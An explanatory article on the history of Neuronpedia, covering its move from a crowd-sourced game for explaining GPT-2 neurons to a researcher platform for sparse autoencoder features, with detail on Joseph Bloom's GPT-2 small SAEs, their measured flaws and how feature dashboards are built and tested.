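# How Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom turned Neuronpedia into a platform for sparse autoencoder features

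## What was Neuronpedia before 2024, and why did it turn to sparse autoencoder features?

Neuronpedia is a free website where people can look up what the internal parts of a language model respond to. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on GPT-2 small, the smallest in a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Within weeks it became a game in which members of the public tried to explain the model's neurons one at a time. In early 2024 Lin gave up the game and, working with the researcher Joseph Bloom, rebuilt the site for specialists who study the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a model, rather than individual neurons. Users can now search more than 50 million features and similar objects on the site.

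### Neurons, and why they are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. GPT-2 small does this in twelve layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added. The layers contain neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per token, called its activation. Researchers use the same word for the whole list of numbers at some point in the model, such as the 768 in the residual stream.

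The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works, but often the passages have nothing in common or fall into several unrelated groups. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic.

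One proposed cause is superposition. A model may benefit from representing far more concepts than it has neurons. Because only a few of those concepts appear in any one passage, the model can represent each with its own combination of neurons, and these combinations can overlap with only a little interference. Each neuron then belongs to many combinations, so the passages that activate it most strongly seem unrelated.

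Superposition is a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues also show that neurons can end up polysemantic without it. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and sees four equally common kinds of context, A to D, each always followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly but has to split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces error, so it favours the neuron that responds to two kinds of context. The Anthropic team had hoped to train models whose neurons were readable from the start. They managed to train models in which neurons mostly activated one at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic, so they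 gave up the idea. The remaining option was to take a finished model and redescribe its activations in units that are easier to interpret.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Write x for the activations at one token, for instance the 768 numbers of the residual stream. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes

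f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, b_enc and b_dec are offsets that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result f is a long list of numbers, none of them negative, with one entry for each feature. In Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small it has about 25,000 entries, against 768 in x. The second half, the decoder, tries to get x back:

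x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations and belongs to one feature. (Lin's early posts call the features themselves "directions".) The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the columns whose features are active, plus a constant. The full set of columns is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

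L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is large when the reconstruction is poor. Minimizing this error alone would not produce readable features, because 25,000 columns can be combined in endless ways to write any list of 768 numbers, and most of those ways use a great many columns at once. The L1 penalty ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations, so training favors an SAE that can rebuild x from a few dozen features over one that needs thousands. The constant λ weights the penalty, so a higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In the Anthropic version every column has length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and stretching the columns, without making f any sparser.

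Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder over more powerful methods for this kind of problem, partly because it can handle billions of data points and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access.

The loss used to train an SAE doesn't measure whether its features are meaningful. People learned by inspecting features that they often make sense to a human reader. The Anthropic team report that they searched for a single number to tell them whether an SAE was working and never found a satisfactory one. Somebody therefore has to look at the features, and there are tens of thousands per layer, which is a fair part of the case for a website.

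### The neuron game

Lin had left his previous startup and asked the careers charity 80,000 Hours for advice. It put him in touch with William Saunders, who advised him informally on what safety researchers might find useful. Saunders had co-written *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI had published that May, and had devised its scoring method.

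In this method, GPT-4 first reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. A model then simulates the neuron by predicting, from the explanation alone, how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of some text. Finally, the explanation is scored by how well the simulated activations match the real ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives an example of an explanation: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

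OpenAI ran this on all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI said that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than humans. A little over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

If humans could explain neurons better than GPT-4, they could write the explanations instead. A commenter under *New OpenAI Paper*, a thread about the result on the forum LessWrong, suggested turning neurons into a crowd-sourced game like Foldit, in which players fold proteins. Lin built one. On his project page at Manifund, a charitable funding site, a visitor asked why the network could not write the explanations itself. Lin replied that it already did, but that the results "aren't great", which was why he wanted people. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) also recalls a longer-term hope that the human explanations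 might be used to fine-tune models to explain neurons accurately.

The first version of Neuronpedia was a word-association puzzle. A player saw one neuron from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with the passages that activated it most, and either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. The site then scored each new explanation using OpenAI's simulation. Each score cost Lin about $0.24 of his own money, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, and soon raised the limit to ten.

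The scoring gave little weight to context. If a neuron's top passages contained "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation would be "cat" with a colour in front of it. Lin found that "cat" alone would often score higher, so players who chased points would learn to write worse explanations.

### The wrong unit

Lin had anticipated the larger problem when he announced the game. He listed ways it could fail, including that neurons might be the wrong unit and that the site might not manage to switch to the right one.

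The first people to try the game immediately focused on that item. A commenter named Adam, who was building a viewer for the residual stream, was given a neuron whose automatic explanation was about expressing personal emotions. The explanation did not fit, and he could not think of a better one. He thought that two neurons can activate on similar-looking text and still do different jobs, and that nobody can see the difference without knowing what each one reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher whose Neuroscope site had supplied some of the game's data, thought polysemantic neurons were a nearly insurmountable problem for this kind of project, but not one that made the website unworkable. He suggested adding a button for neurons that were just a mess.

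Other players looked for workarounds. One wanted to enter a neuron's meanings separately, such as the letter c in the middle of a word and the names of towns near Berlin. Lin answered that an explanation joined with "or" should earn credit for both halves, then conceded that this would get unwieldy for a neuron with four or five meanings. Probably no rule for writing explanations could have fixed this, because the neurons themselves had several meanings.

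Hoagy Cunningham proposed that Neuronpedia use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons. He and his colleagues had been training SAEs, whose features were easier to interpret than neurons, though they did not capture everything in the activations. He offered to produce features for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the layer the game was using. His collaborator Logan Riggs was also willing to supply data, but thought it better to wait until the technique had settled. Lin told Cunningham that moving beyond neurons was a high priority and that he wanted to do it in the next major update.

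Lin included features from Cunningham, Riggs and Aiden Ewart alongside the neurons in version 1.0, which came out later in 2023. There were only about 3,000 features that ever activated, about 800 of them rather weakly, because the researchers were short of time and Lin was short of graphics processors. Version 1.0 was otherwise more of a game than ever, with pixel art, levels, pets, a leaderboard, and a "dig" mode in which players checked each other's explanations and earned bones to spend on hats.

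Lin's counts of the explanations the game produced vary. At the version 1.0 release, he reported over 3,000 from players, more than half of which had outscored GPT-4's. Around the start of February 2024, he reported about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 verifications in an update on Manifund. In March 2025, he put the total at over 10,000 explanations from users, half of them better than GPT-4's. The 20,000 may include machine-written explanations, since only the other two figures are expressly for players. "Better than GPT-4's" means a higher score, but the scoring method is known to overlook context, and GPT-4's explanations mostly scored poorly.

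### From players to researchers

The change of audience took about eight weeks. On January 31, 2024, *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (Lin, 2024) announced that the site now held the features of an SAE that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 small. The post counts 325,000 active features, more than a hundred times the 3,000 of the year before. Lin compared the features with neurons, mostly favorably, and invited researchers to send him their own features to host. He had not dropped the game, and the Manifund update that linked to this post also listed two new game modes.

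Two days later, on February 2, Bloom (2024) released one SAE for each of GPT2-Small's twelve layers in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom was then in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, where Nanda was one of his two mentors. Without being asked, Lin had already processed about the first 3,000 features of every layer and put them online, which he announced in the comments. He named the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". One commenter welcomed Neuronpedia's attention to SAE features and predicted that it would go much better than neuron interpretability had.

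That first batch was about an eighth of the roughly 295,000 features Bloom had released, and the two men then uploaded the rest. In his next update on Manifund, Lin announced that the site was "fully pivoting" to a tool for researchers and winding down the game. Lin and Bloom published the formal notice, *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024), on March 25.

Lin later explained that the game, though interesting, was "catering to one facet of a specific research question", and that he wanted to serve more researchers. He credited Joseph Bloom's guidance for the change.

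Neuronpedia already held SAE features from two other groups when Bloom published his, so he deserves only part of the credit for getting them onto the site. Cunningham had argued for them within weeks of the launch, and Lin had agreed at once. Lin was also courting researchers by January 31. Until then Lin had been adding features to a game, and the decision to drop it does seem to date from Bloom's arrival. After that, a working SAE researcher was using the site daily and telling Lin what to build next.

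Bloom's influence also shows in descriptions of the project. He had trained in computational biology, and in his release post he compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, a measurement method that cures nothing by itself but supports much of modern biology. Lin had referred to crosswords and Wordle in his earlier pitches. After he and Bloom began to collaborate, he rewrote his funding request and used the shared databases of genes and proteins as the model for Neuronpedia.

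### Work and money

*Announcing Neuronpedia* says that Lin worked full-time on engineering, design and product, while Bloom helped with high-level direction and product management. The Manifund request gives more detail about Bloom, who tried out the tools in his own research, ranked what to build, brought in other researchers, and trained and uploaded new SAEs. Bloom had his own funding as an independent researcher. Lin did all the coding, design, bug fixing and grant seeking, and said he worked more than 70 hours a week.

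Lin had been doing this with very little money. His first outside funding was $2,500 from Austin Chen of Manifund, who paid it retroactively for a working demo that he thought was worth $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Chen was confident in the website's quality but much less confident that it would help AI safety. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several grant-making funds, later gave a $25,000 grant. This was probably the three-month grant that Lin said was about to run out when version 1.0 appeared. By February 9, 2024, a week after Bloom's release, Lin had spent all the funding and was paying the bills himself.

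So Lin was looking for a new funder in the same weeks that he was changing the product. His new request was for $250,000 for one year. About $90,000 would go to taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month to servers and databases, $3,000 a month to contractors and other help, and the rest to his living costs. Lin gave the dates as February 2023 to February 2024, which must be a mistake, since the site did not exist in February 2023 and that period was already over. He presumably meant the twelve months from February 2024.

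The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, funded the project for one year. It was a likely funder for the new version because it had also supported Cunningham and Riggs in their work on SAEs, according to its grant report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Zhang, the report's main author, ranked SAE research among the most meaningful advances of 2023 in AI safety and interpretability, while admitting to not being an expert in the field. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone whether the need for a grant pushed Lin away from the game, and his own history of the site does not mention it.

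## What did Bloom release for GPT-2 small, and how good was it?

On February 2, 2024, Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, one per layer. Each has a dictionary 32 times as wide as the 768-dimensional residual stream, which gives 24,576 features per SAE and 294,912 in total. Each SAE works on the residual stream as it enters that layer, so the layer 0 SAE works on the token's vector before any layer has added to it, and none of the twelve covers what the last layer adds.

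Bloom picked GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had studied it so much that it had become a standard model for their work, though it is not very capable. He picked the residual stream because at any layer it holds the sum of everything earlier layers have written to it. With an SAE at every layer, a researcher can study how the model builds a late feature out of earlier ones. Because every dictionary is the same size, researchers can also learn about the layers by comparing their SAEs.

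The features Bloom presented include one in layer 2 that makes the first names of presidents more likely, one in layer 5 for thanks and apologies, and one in layer 10 for violence and conflict. Lin soon found a Star Wars feature for which his explanation scored 96 out of 100, a score hardly any neuron had reached. These are hand-picked examples, and Bloom wrote that he had not yet analysed the dictionaries extensively.

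### The recipe

Bloom trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The L1 coefficient λ was 8 × 10⁻⁵ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 4 × 10⁻⁴. He kept activations from about 500,000 tokens in a buffer, and refilled and shuffled it whenever training had used half of them, so that no batch contained too many activations from a single text.

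The texts were 128 tokens long, which turned out to matter a great deal. The length is missing from the recipe in Bloom's post and from the model card, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, but Neuronpedia's page for the layer 0 SAE, *0-RES-JB*, now includes it.

Training one SAE took about three hours. A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours and about $10 of GPU time to train an SAE with 50,000 features on a billion tokens, with similar results. The new job used half as many features and three-tenths as many tokens, making it about 6.7 times smaller, which accounts for the whole reduction in time. It doesn't explain why the resulting SAE was about as good.

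### Dead and dense features

Most of Bloom's explanation was about dead features. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. If a feature's input is negative on every token, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the feature stays dead. The usual fix was resampling, which gives dead features new weights partway through training. This disrupts the rest of the SAE, which then takes a long time to stabilize. Bloom had been resampling three times in every run.

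Lowering λ results in fewer dead features but more dense ones, which activate on more than one token in 100, or even one in 10. People can seldom make sense of dense features, but these features improve the reconstruction so much that an SAE with too many of them can have excellent statistics, as happened in some of Bloom's earlier runs. He came to rely on a histogram of how often each feature activates. In a healthy histogram, most features activate between once in 1,000 tokens and once in 10,000 or 100,000.

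Bloom credited three changes with getting him there. One was learning-rate warm-up, which starts training with small steps and gradually increases them to full size. Arthur Conmy, his other mentor, had found that this saves features that would otherwise die early in training.

Another was a better starting value for b_dec, the constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Bloom set it to the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. He had checked a few finished SAEs and found that b_dec ended up closer to the geometric median than to the mean, so it made sense to start there. Anthropic had already recommended this, but he hadn't implemented it. He said the mean might work just as well.

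Bloom expected the most from ghost gradients, a change he had learned about from an Anthropic update that January. Once a feature has gone 5,000 training steps without activating, it counts as dead, and the training program adds a term to the loss. For dead features only, this term replaces the ReLU with an exponential, whose slope is never zero, and trains them to reconstruct x − x̂, the part of the activations that the live features fail to reconstruct. The dead features gradually become more useful until they activate again.

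Within a day of the release, someone noticed that Bloom's code applied the exponential to the output of the ReLU instead of replacing the ReLU with it. A dead feature's input to the ReLU is negative for every text, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the exponential of that is always 1. Because this value never changes, the encoder weights get no gradient, which is the problem that ghost gradients were meant to solve.

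After more experiments, Bloom added a correction at the top of his post saying that ghost gradients had not worked as intended. The later layers had few dead features because he had also made the dictionary smaller, which leaves fewer features unused. He still thought the SAEs were quite good, and found that a correct version of ghost gradients reduced the dead features further. The model card still includes ghost gradients in the recipe, with no note about the bug.

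### The measurements

Bloom published the same statistics for every layer. Four of the twelve show the pattern:

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Live features | Cross-entropy loss with the SAE | Increase over the original 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.61 | 99.7% | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 100% | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 | 0.27 |

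Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It falls with depth until the last layer, where it rises slightly.

Nearly all the dead features are in layers 0 to 3, where between 14% and 20% of the dictionary never activates. Across the twelve SAEs, about 17,900 features are dead, or 6%. From layer 6 onwards, every feature is live and the reconstruction is worse than in the early layers, so the dictionary was probably larger than necessary for the first layers and too small for the later ones. In his training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom suggested training larger SAEs on the later layers.

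L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, then drops. Georg Lang suggested to Bloom that the training method might be responsible. Activations are larger in later layers, and if they double in size, the squared error quadruples while the L1 penalty only doubles, so a fixed λ encourages sparsity less strongly. However, a commenter quoted a line of Bloom's code that divides the squared error by the length of the activation vector after subtracting the average activation. With that division, both terms roughly double, and their relative weight hardly changes. If Bloom used that line to train these twelve SAEs, Lang's explanation fails, and GPT-2 small may really have more features active per token in its later layers.

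Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of p. This is e^−3.3, or 3.7%, for the original model and e^−3.57, or 2.8%, when the layer 11 SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activations. The ratio is e^−0.27 ≈ 0.76, a drop of about 24%. The same calculation gives drops of 2% at layer 0 and 14% at layers 5 and 8.

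Bloom's training report also gives a normalized score, on which the original model gets 1 and a model with its residual stream wiped out gets 0. He warned that this score overstates the quality of SAEs like his. Wiping out the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

### How bad is an increase of 0.3?

In his post, Bloom called the reconstruction scores "pretty good" because the loss stayed below 3.6 at every layer. One commenter thought that an increase in loss of up to 0.3 was substantial. That is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on the Pile, a text collection, so by that measure a single SAE could undo the benefit of making a model seven times larger.

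The commenter also pointed out that Bloom had inserted only one SAE at a time. With all twelve in place, the total error might equal the sum of the individual errors or exceed it. If the errors added, Bloom's figures would give an increase in loss of about 1.7, and the right token would get less than a fifth of its original probability. Bloom had not tried inserting several at once, though he had seen errors from an early layer propagate to later ones.

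Another commenter guessed that the comparison with Pythia was probably about right, but said an exact comparison was impossible because GPT-2 and Pythia divide text into tokens differently, the test texts were different, and there is no smaller GPT-2 to compare with. Bloom accepted the criticism and proposed changing his claim to "pretty good as compared to our previous results". He admitted that the lost performance bothered him quite a bit.

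He also thought a small measurement error could do a lot of damage. In DNA sequencing, one or two wrong letters can kill a bacterium that has to use the resulting gene. A small experiment of his suggested that SAEs might have a similar problem. He looked at an attention head, a component that copies information from one token to another, which was reading from "Mary" and not from "John". When he rebuilt the residual stream from only the three most active features, the head still read from "Mary". When he replaced "John" with "Martha", he needed more features to get the same result. So weakly active features may carry the finer distinctions, which an SAE could lose by getting those features slightly wrong.

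A further reply questioned whether the loss mattered, since explaining a narrow task, or monitoring or steering a model, doesn't require a reconstruction that performs as well as the original on all text. The critic answered that without such a reconstruction there is little reason to believe the features are the variables the model computes with. In the extreme case of a single token, the activations at each layer are one fixed vector. Treating that vector as a feature gives a perfect reconstruction, and connecting each layer's feature to the next gives a complete explanation of the model, but that explanation is worthless on any other text.

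Real SAEs process far more than one token, but the critic feared a milder form of the same problem. Because a network has a limited size, it probably handles many tasks with a smaller number of general algorithms. If researchers can explain the network only with a separate set of features for each task, and those sets don't combine into one good reconstruction, they have probably missed those algorithms. Their predictions about new situations would then be unreliable, and the critic especially worried about predictions of deception. The critic considered good reconstruction on all text necessary for trust, but not sufficient.

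The other side doubted that models work this way. A large model's abilities might come from a huge number of crude rules of thumb, in which case we should expect separate explanations for separate tasks. Some explanations of narrow behaviour had also held up on new examples. The commenter who doubted the critic on this point admitted that proving either of them right would be very hard.

The critic is right that success on a narrow task is weak evidence that a feature is real. This doesn't show that Bloom's features are wrong, since a dictionary could contain many of the right variables and still lack others. But Bloom had proposed roughly the same test himself. In the original post, he wrote that if a sequencer were too unreliable for its DNA to go back into the bacteria, nobody could be sure that it worked. In the comments, he suggested another check from biology: training many SAEs on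 the same model to see whether they find the same features.

### Texts longer than 128 tokens

Another commenter tried to reproduce Bloom's figures for layers 1 and 7. The L0 values agreed, but the commenter's losses were 5.95 and 4.29, while Bloom's were 3.33 and 3.45. The commenter thought either of them was equally likely to have a bug. Bloom suspected the choice of text, so the commenter switched to OpenWebText and got even higher losses of 6.45 and 4.38. A loss of 6.45 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 0.16%.

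Bloom repeated his measurements on more data and got much the same numbers. He also had the model write text with an SAE in place, and the text read about as well as usual. At one point he thought the two of them were handling b_dec differently, but he withdrew that explanation after finding that it accounted for only some of the cases.

Logan Riggs, whose own SAEs were already on Neuronpedia, found why the results differed. He loaded Bloom's SAEs and got losses close to Bloom's within the first 128 tokens of a text, but the reconstruction was markedly worse after that. Bloom had measured on texts of 128 tokens, while the other commenter had used texts of any length. When the commenter cut the texts to 128 tokens, they reproduced Bloom's numbers.

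The likely cause is how GPT-2 represents word order. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to the residual stream at the start, with a different vector for each of 1,024 positions. Bloom's SAEs were trained on only the first 128 positions, so from position 129 on, the residual stream contains vectors they were never trained to reconstruct. This would also explain why performance dropped so much more at layer 1 than at layer 7, since the position vector presumably makes up more of the residual stream before many layers have added to it.

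Pythia models handle position differently, using rotary embeddings, which work inside the attention heads and add nothing to the residual stream. The commenter had trained SAEs on a small Pythia model, also with texts of at most 128 tokens, and those SAEs did not break down on longer texts. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the commenter had also trained on texts of varying length. According to a later reply, the problem occurs only with both learned position vectors and short training texts, so changing either would fix it. Bloom said he would train on longer texts in future.

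His published losses are therefore correct, but only for short passages. GPT-2 small can read 1,024 tokens at once, but the SAEs are dependable only for the first 128, or roughly 95 words of English. Someone who runs them on a whole news article has to either cut it into pieces, which hides the earlier context from the model, or distrust the feature activations after the first paragraph or so. The failure is easy to miss if a user checks only how many features are active (L0). In the commenter's test on OpenWebText, L0 was 15 at layer 1 and 59 at layer 7, almost the same as Bloom's values.

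## What does a feature dashboard show, and how does SAELens feed it?

Every feature in Bloom's release has its own Neuronpedia page, which researchers call a feature dashboard. The features are identified only by number, and the dashboard collects the evidence a person needs to guess what each one represents.

### A page for one feature

The Neuronpedia page for feature 23,973 of the layer 2 SAE, for example, has two automatic explanations, which language models generated from the feature's activations using OpenAI's method. The explanation from GPT-3.5 Turbo is "the name 'Johansen'", and the one from GPT-4o mini, a later model, is "repeated mentions of the name 'John.'" The names differ, so at least one explanation is inaccurate.

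The activation density is 0.008%, so the feature activates on about one token in 12,500. That is within the range Bloom considered healthy. A dashboard also shows the top activating examples, with the active tokens highlighted.

The dashboard then lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely and those it makes less likely. The first list includes "ansson", "ansen", "anna" and "anne". With "Joh" in front, these become Johansson, Johansen, Johanna and Johanne. The feature probably activates on "Joh" and helps the model finish the name, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was close and GPT-4o mini was not. The second list, which includes "dress", "holders" and "tumblr", has no obvious theme.

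The numbers beside these tokens are logit weights. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small gets its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each of about 50,000 tokens. A feature f with activation a contributes a · W_dec[f] to the residual stream, where W_dec[f] is the feature's decoder direction. If no later layer reacted to that contribution, it would change the logits by

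a · W_U W_dec[f]

The dashboard shows the highest and lowest weights in W_U W_dec[f]. For the Johansen feature, the highest is 1.16, for "ansson". A stronger activation scales all the weights equally without changing their order, so one matrix multiplication gives the ranking without running the model on any text. The weights leave out the model's final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream, and the effects of all later layers, of which there are ten for a layer 2 feature. Bloom and Lin also published a study of these weights.

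Visitors can type in new text to see how strongly the feature activates on it. They can also comment on the feature, star it, add it to a list, or embed the dashboard in another web page. The dashboard's permanent address has three parts, here gpt2-small, 2-res-jb and 23973. In the middle part, "2" is the layer, "res" stands for residual stream, and "jb" is Joseph Bloom's initials, according to the documentation for Neuronpedia's Python library. Nobody has commented on the Johansen feature or added it to a list, which is probably normal in a set of nearly 295,000 features.

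### Three million tokens

The examples on a dashboard come from a fixed sample of text. For this SAE, the sample is 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, or 3,145,728 tokens. (The number of prompts happens to equal the number of features.) At a density of 0.008%, the Johansen feature should activate on about 250 of those tokens, which is plenty for a dashboard.

Rarer features are harder to judge. A feature that activates once in a million tokens will have about three examples in the dashboard sample. If its activations are scattered at random, there is a 4% chance of getting none. For a feature that activates once in ten million tokens, the chance is 73%. Bloom's training runs used about 95 times as many tokens as the dashboard sample, so a feature can activate during training and still have an empty dashboard.

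Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether better-chosen text could activate apparently dead features. They sampled 1,850 features of Google's Gemma-2 2B model that were dead according to Neuronpedia, and built prompts for each one from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. This activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the MLP layers, the parts of the model that contain its neurons. Nearly three-quarters of the successes came from prompts with a start-of-text marker and a single token. Because these prompts are artificial, some of the features may never activate on ordinary writing. Still, the results show that "dead" on a dashboard means only that the feature did not activate on the text sampled.

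The sample is also limited in passage length. In the comments under *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Bloom explained that the site uses passages of the same length as those in training. This suits his SAEs, which work badly beyond 128 tokens, but it also means that readers can't see that problem in the examples.

### "Red", "crimson", "love" and "hate"

Even a common feature can have misleading examples. Lin ran into this in January 2024, when he had just put OpenAI's features for GPT-2 small online and was looking for one that represented the colour red.

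The site ran his search text through the model and ranked the features by activation. When he searched for "red", the top feature responded to those letters anywhere, even inside "Credentials". Only about 35% of its activations were about the colour. He then tried "My favorite color is red." and sorted the results by their activation on the last word. One promising feature had "red jumpsuit" among its examples, but it also activated on "rediscovered" and "redraw". The top examples for another feature, in layer 1, all referred to the colour, including "red door" and "shimmery red".

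But a feature for the colour and a feature for the word "red" standing alone would have the same top examples. To tell them apart, Lin copied one of the passages into the test box and changed "red" to "crimson". The feature still activated, though much more weakly, and it activated most on "crimson" in a passage that named many other colours. It also activated on "My favorite color is crimson." This is decent evidence that the feature responds to more than the word "red".

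In another test, he found that a feature with "insight" in its top examples also activated on "insightful" and "intuition", but not on the control word "absurd". A single control word is weak evidence, but it does rule out a feature that activates on every abstract word.

The clearest failure was a layer 3 feature for which OpenAI had supplied only 20 top examples, all of the word "love". The feature did not activate when Lin replaced "love" with "like", but it did when he used "hate", so it may respond to strong feelings of either kind. GPT-4 had explained it as a feature about love because it was working from the same sort of examples, and an automatic explanation can't correct for a bad sample of text.

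If "love" is common and produces slightly higher activations than "hate", it will fill all 20 places no matter how often the feature activates on "hate". Lin considered merging examples with the same top token and showing a count, but this would also merge uses of the token in different contexts. He preferred to group examples by similarity of meaning. Another remedy is to include some passages with weaker activations, as Anthropic did in 2023. In spring 2024, developers added activation bins to the data that Bloom's library prepares for Neuronpedia, according to a copy of the change log at the security company Safety CLI. With bins, a dashboard can show examples at several levels of activation.

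Lin also compared features with neurons on a passage about the *Odyssey*. He counted a match when the feature or neuron had the same top token as the passage. All of the top 25 features matched, but only four of the top 25 neurons did. The features did worse in later layers, which puzzled him. The test may be partly responsible, because a late feature might respond to a whole context or prepare the next word, and would then fail a test based on matching tokens.

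*Announcing Neuronpedia* says live testing is needed because top examples are unreliable. Lin and Bloom considered it crucial for checking whether a researcher has understood a feature. Live testing requires servers that keep the model and its SAEs running. Soon after Lin published his tests, a burst of simultaneous searches, apparently from one anonymous visitor, crashed the server while he slept. Live testing also depends on someone thinking of the right word to try, and Lin learned about "hate" only because he typed it in.

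### Explaining a feature by its effects

Top examples and most live tests show what activates a feature, but they show little about its effect on the model's output, which can differ from what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on passages about bidding and competition, but whose logit weights are high for "war". This suggests that the feature helps the model write phrases like "bidding war".

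They compared three kinds of evidence for writing explanations. The first was activating examples, for which they used Neuronpedia's published explanations where these existed. The second was the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights. For the third, they forced the feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' logits changed most.

Each explanation then faced two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. In the output test, a language model read three sets of text. The researchers had generated one set with the feature turned up and the other two with random features turned up, and the judge had to pick the set that fitted the explanation. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The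 results for Gemma-2's residual stream features were:

| Evidence behind the explanation | Passed input test | Passed output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Logit weights | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Changes in logits when the feature is turned up | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three together | 66.6% | 64.9% |

The usual method passes the output test less than half the time on these features, which is a problem for anyone who picks a feature by its explanation to steer a model. Combining the evidence improves results on both tests. But logit weights don't always do better on the output test. For Llama-3.1's residual stream features, explanations from logit weights passed 64.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for explanations from activating examples.

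Logit weights have the further problem that they leave out the later layers. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, measured how much this matters. They turned up features of GPT-2 small, using an SAE from OpenAI, and noted the 25 tokens that each feature promoted most. On average, only 12.6% of these, about three, were among the 25 tokens with the highest logit weights. The authors' alternative replaces the formula above with

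W_U [∏(I + J)] W_dec[f]

Each J describes how one later attention or MLP block responds to a small change in the residual stream, and I is the part of the change that bypasses the block unaltered. Setting every J to zero gives the ordinary logit weights. The full version raised the overlap to 15.2%, or nearly four tokens in 25, but still missed most of the promoted tokens. Both methods did worst on features in early layers, whose effects pass through the most layers. The neat list for the Johansen feature in layer 2 therefore needs to be checked by switching the feature off.

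In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ran that sort of check on larger models. They found that the ten most promoted tokens were similar to one another for about a quarter of Gemma-2's features, though that share depends on the thresholds they set. They then switched off a sample of such features in Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of equal size. A coherent token list therefore usually reflects a real effect.

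A reader may learn very little from the list for the other three-quarters of the features. Some of those features may have effects that no list of tokens can show, such as changing which earlier words the next layer's attention heads read from.

### From Anthropic's dashboards to Neuronpedia's

Anthropic published the original dashboards in 2023 with its paper on SAEs. Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher, wrote an open-source reproduction called sae_vis and announced it in *SAE-VIS* (2024). sae_vis can show the examples for a given feature or the features that score highest on a given prompt. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team commented that it had saved them from writing their own.

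Bloom at first copied McDougall's code into his training library, with permission, and later switched to sae_vis as a separate package. In May 2024, the library's front page (Bloom and Chanin, 2024, *SAE Lens*) still directed readers to sae_vis for dashboards. By mid-July, the tutorials used *SAEDashboard*, a fork of sae_vis published by Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

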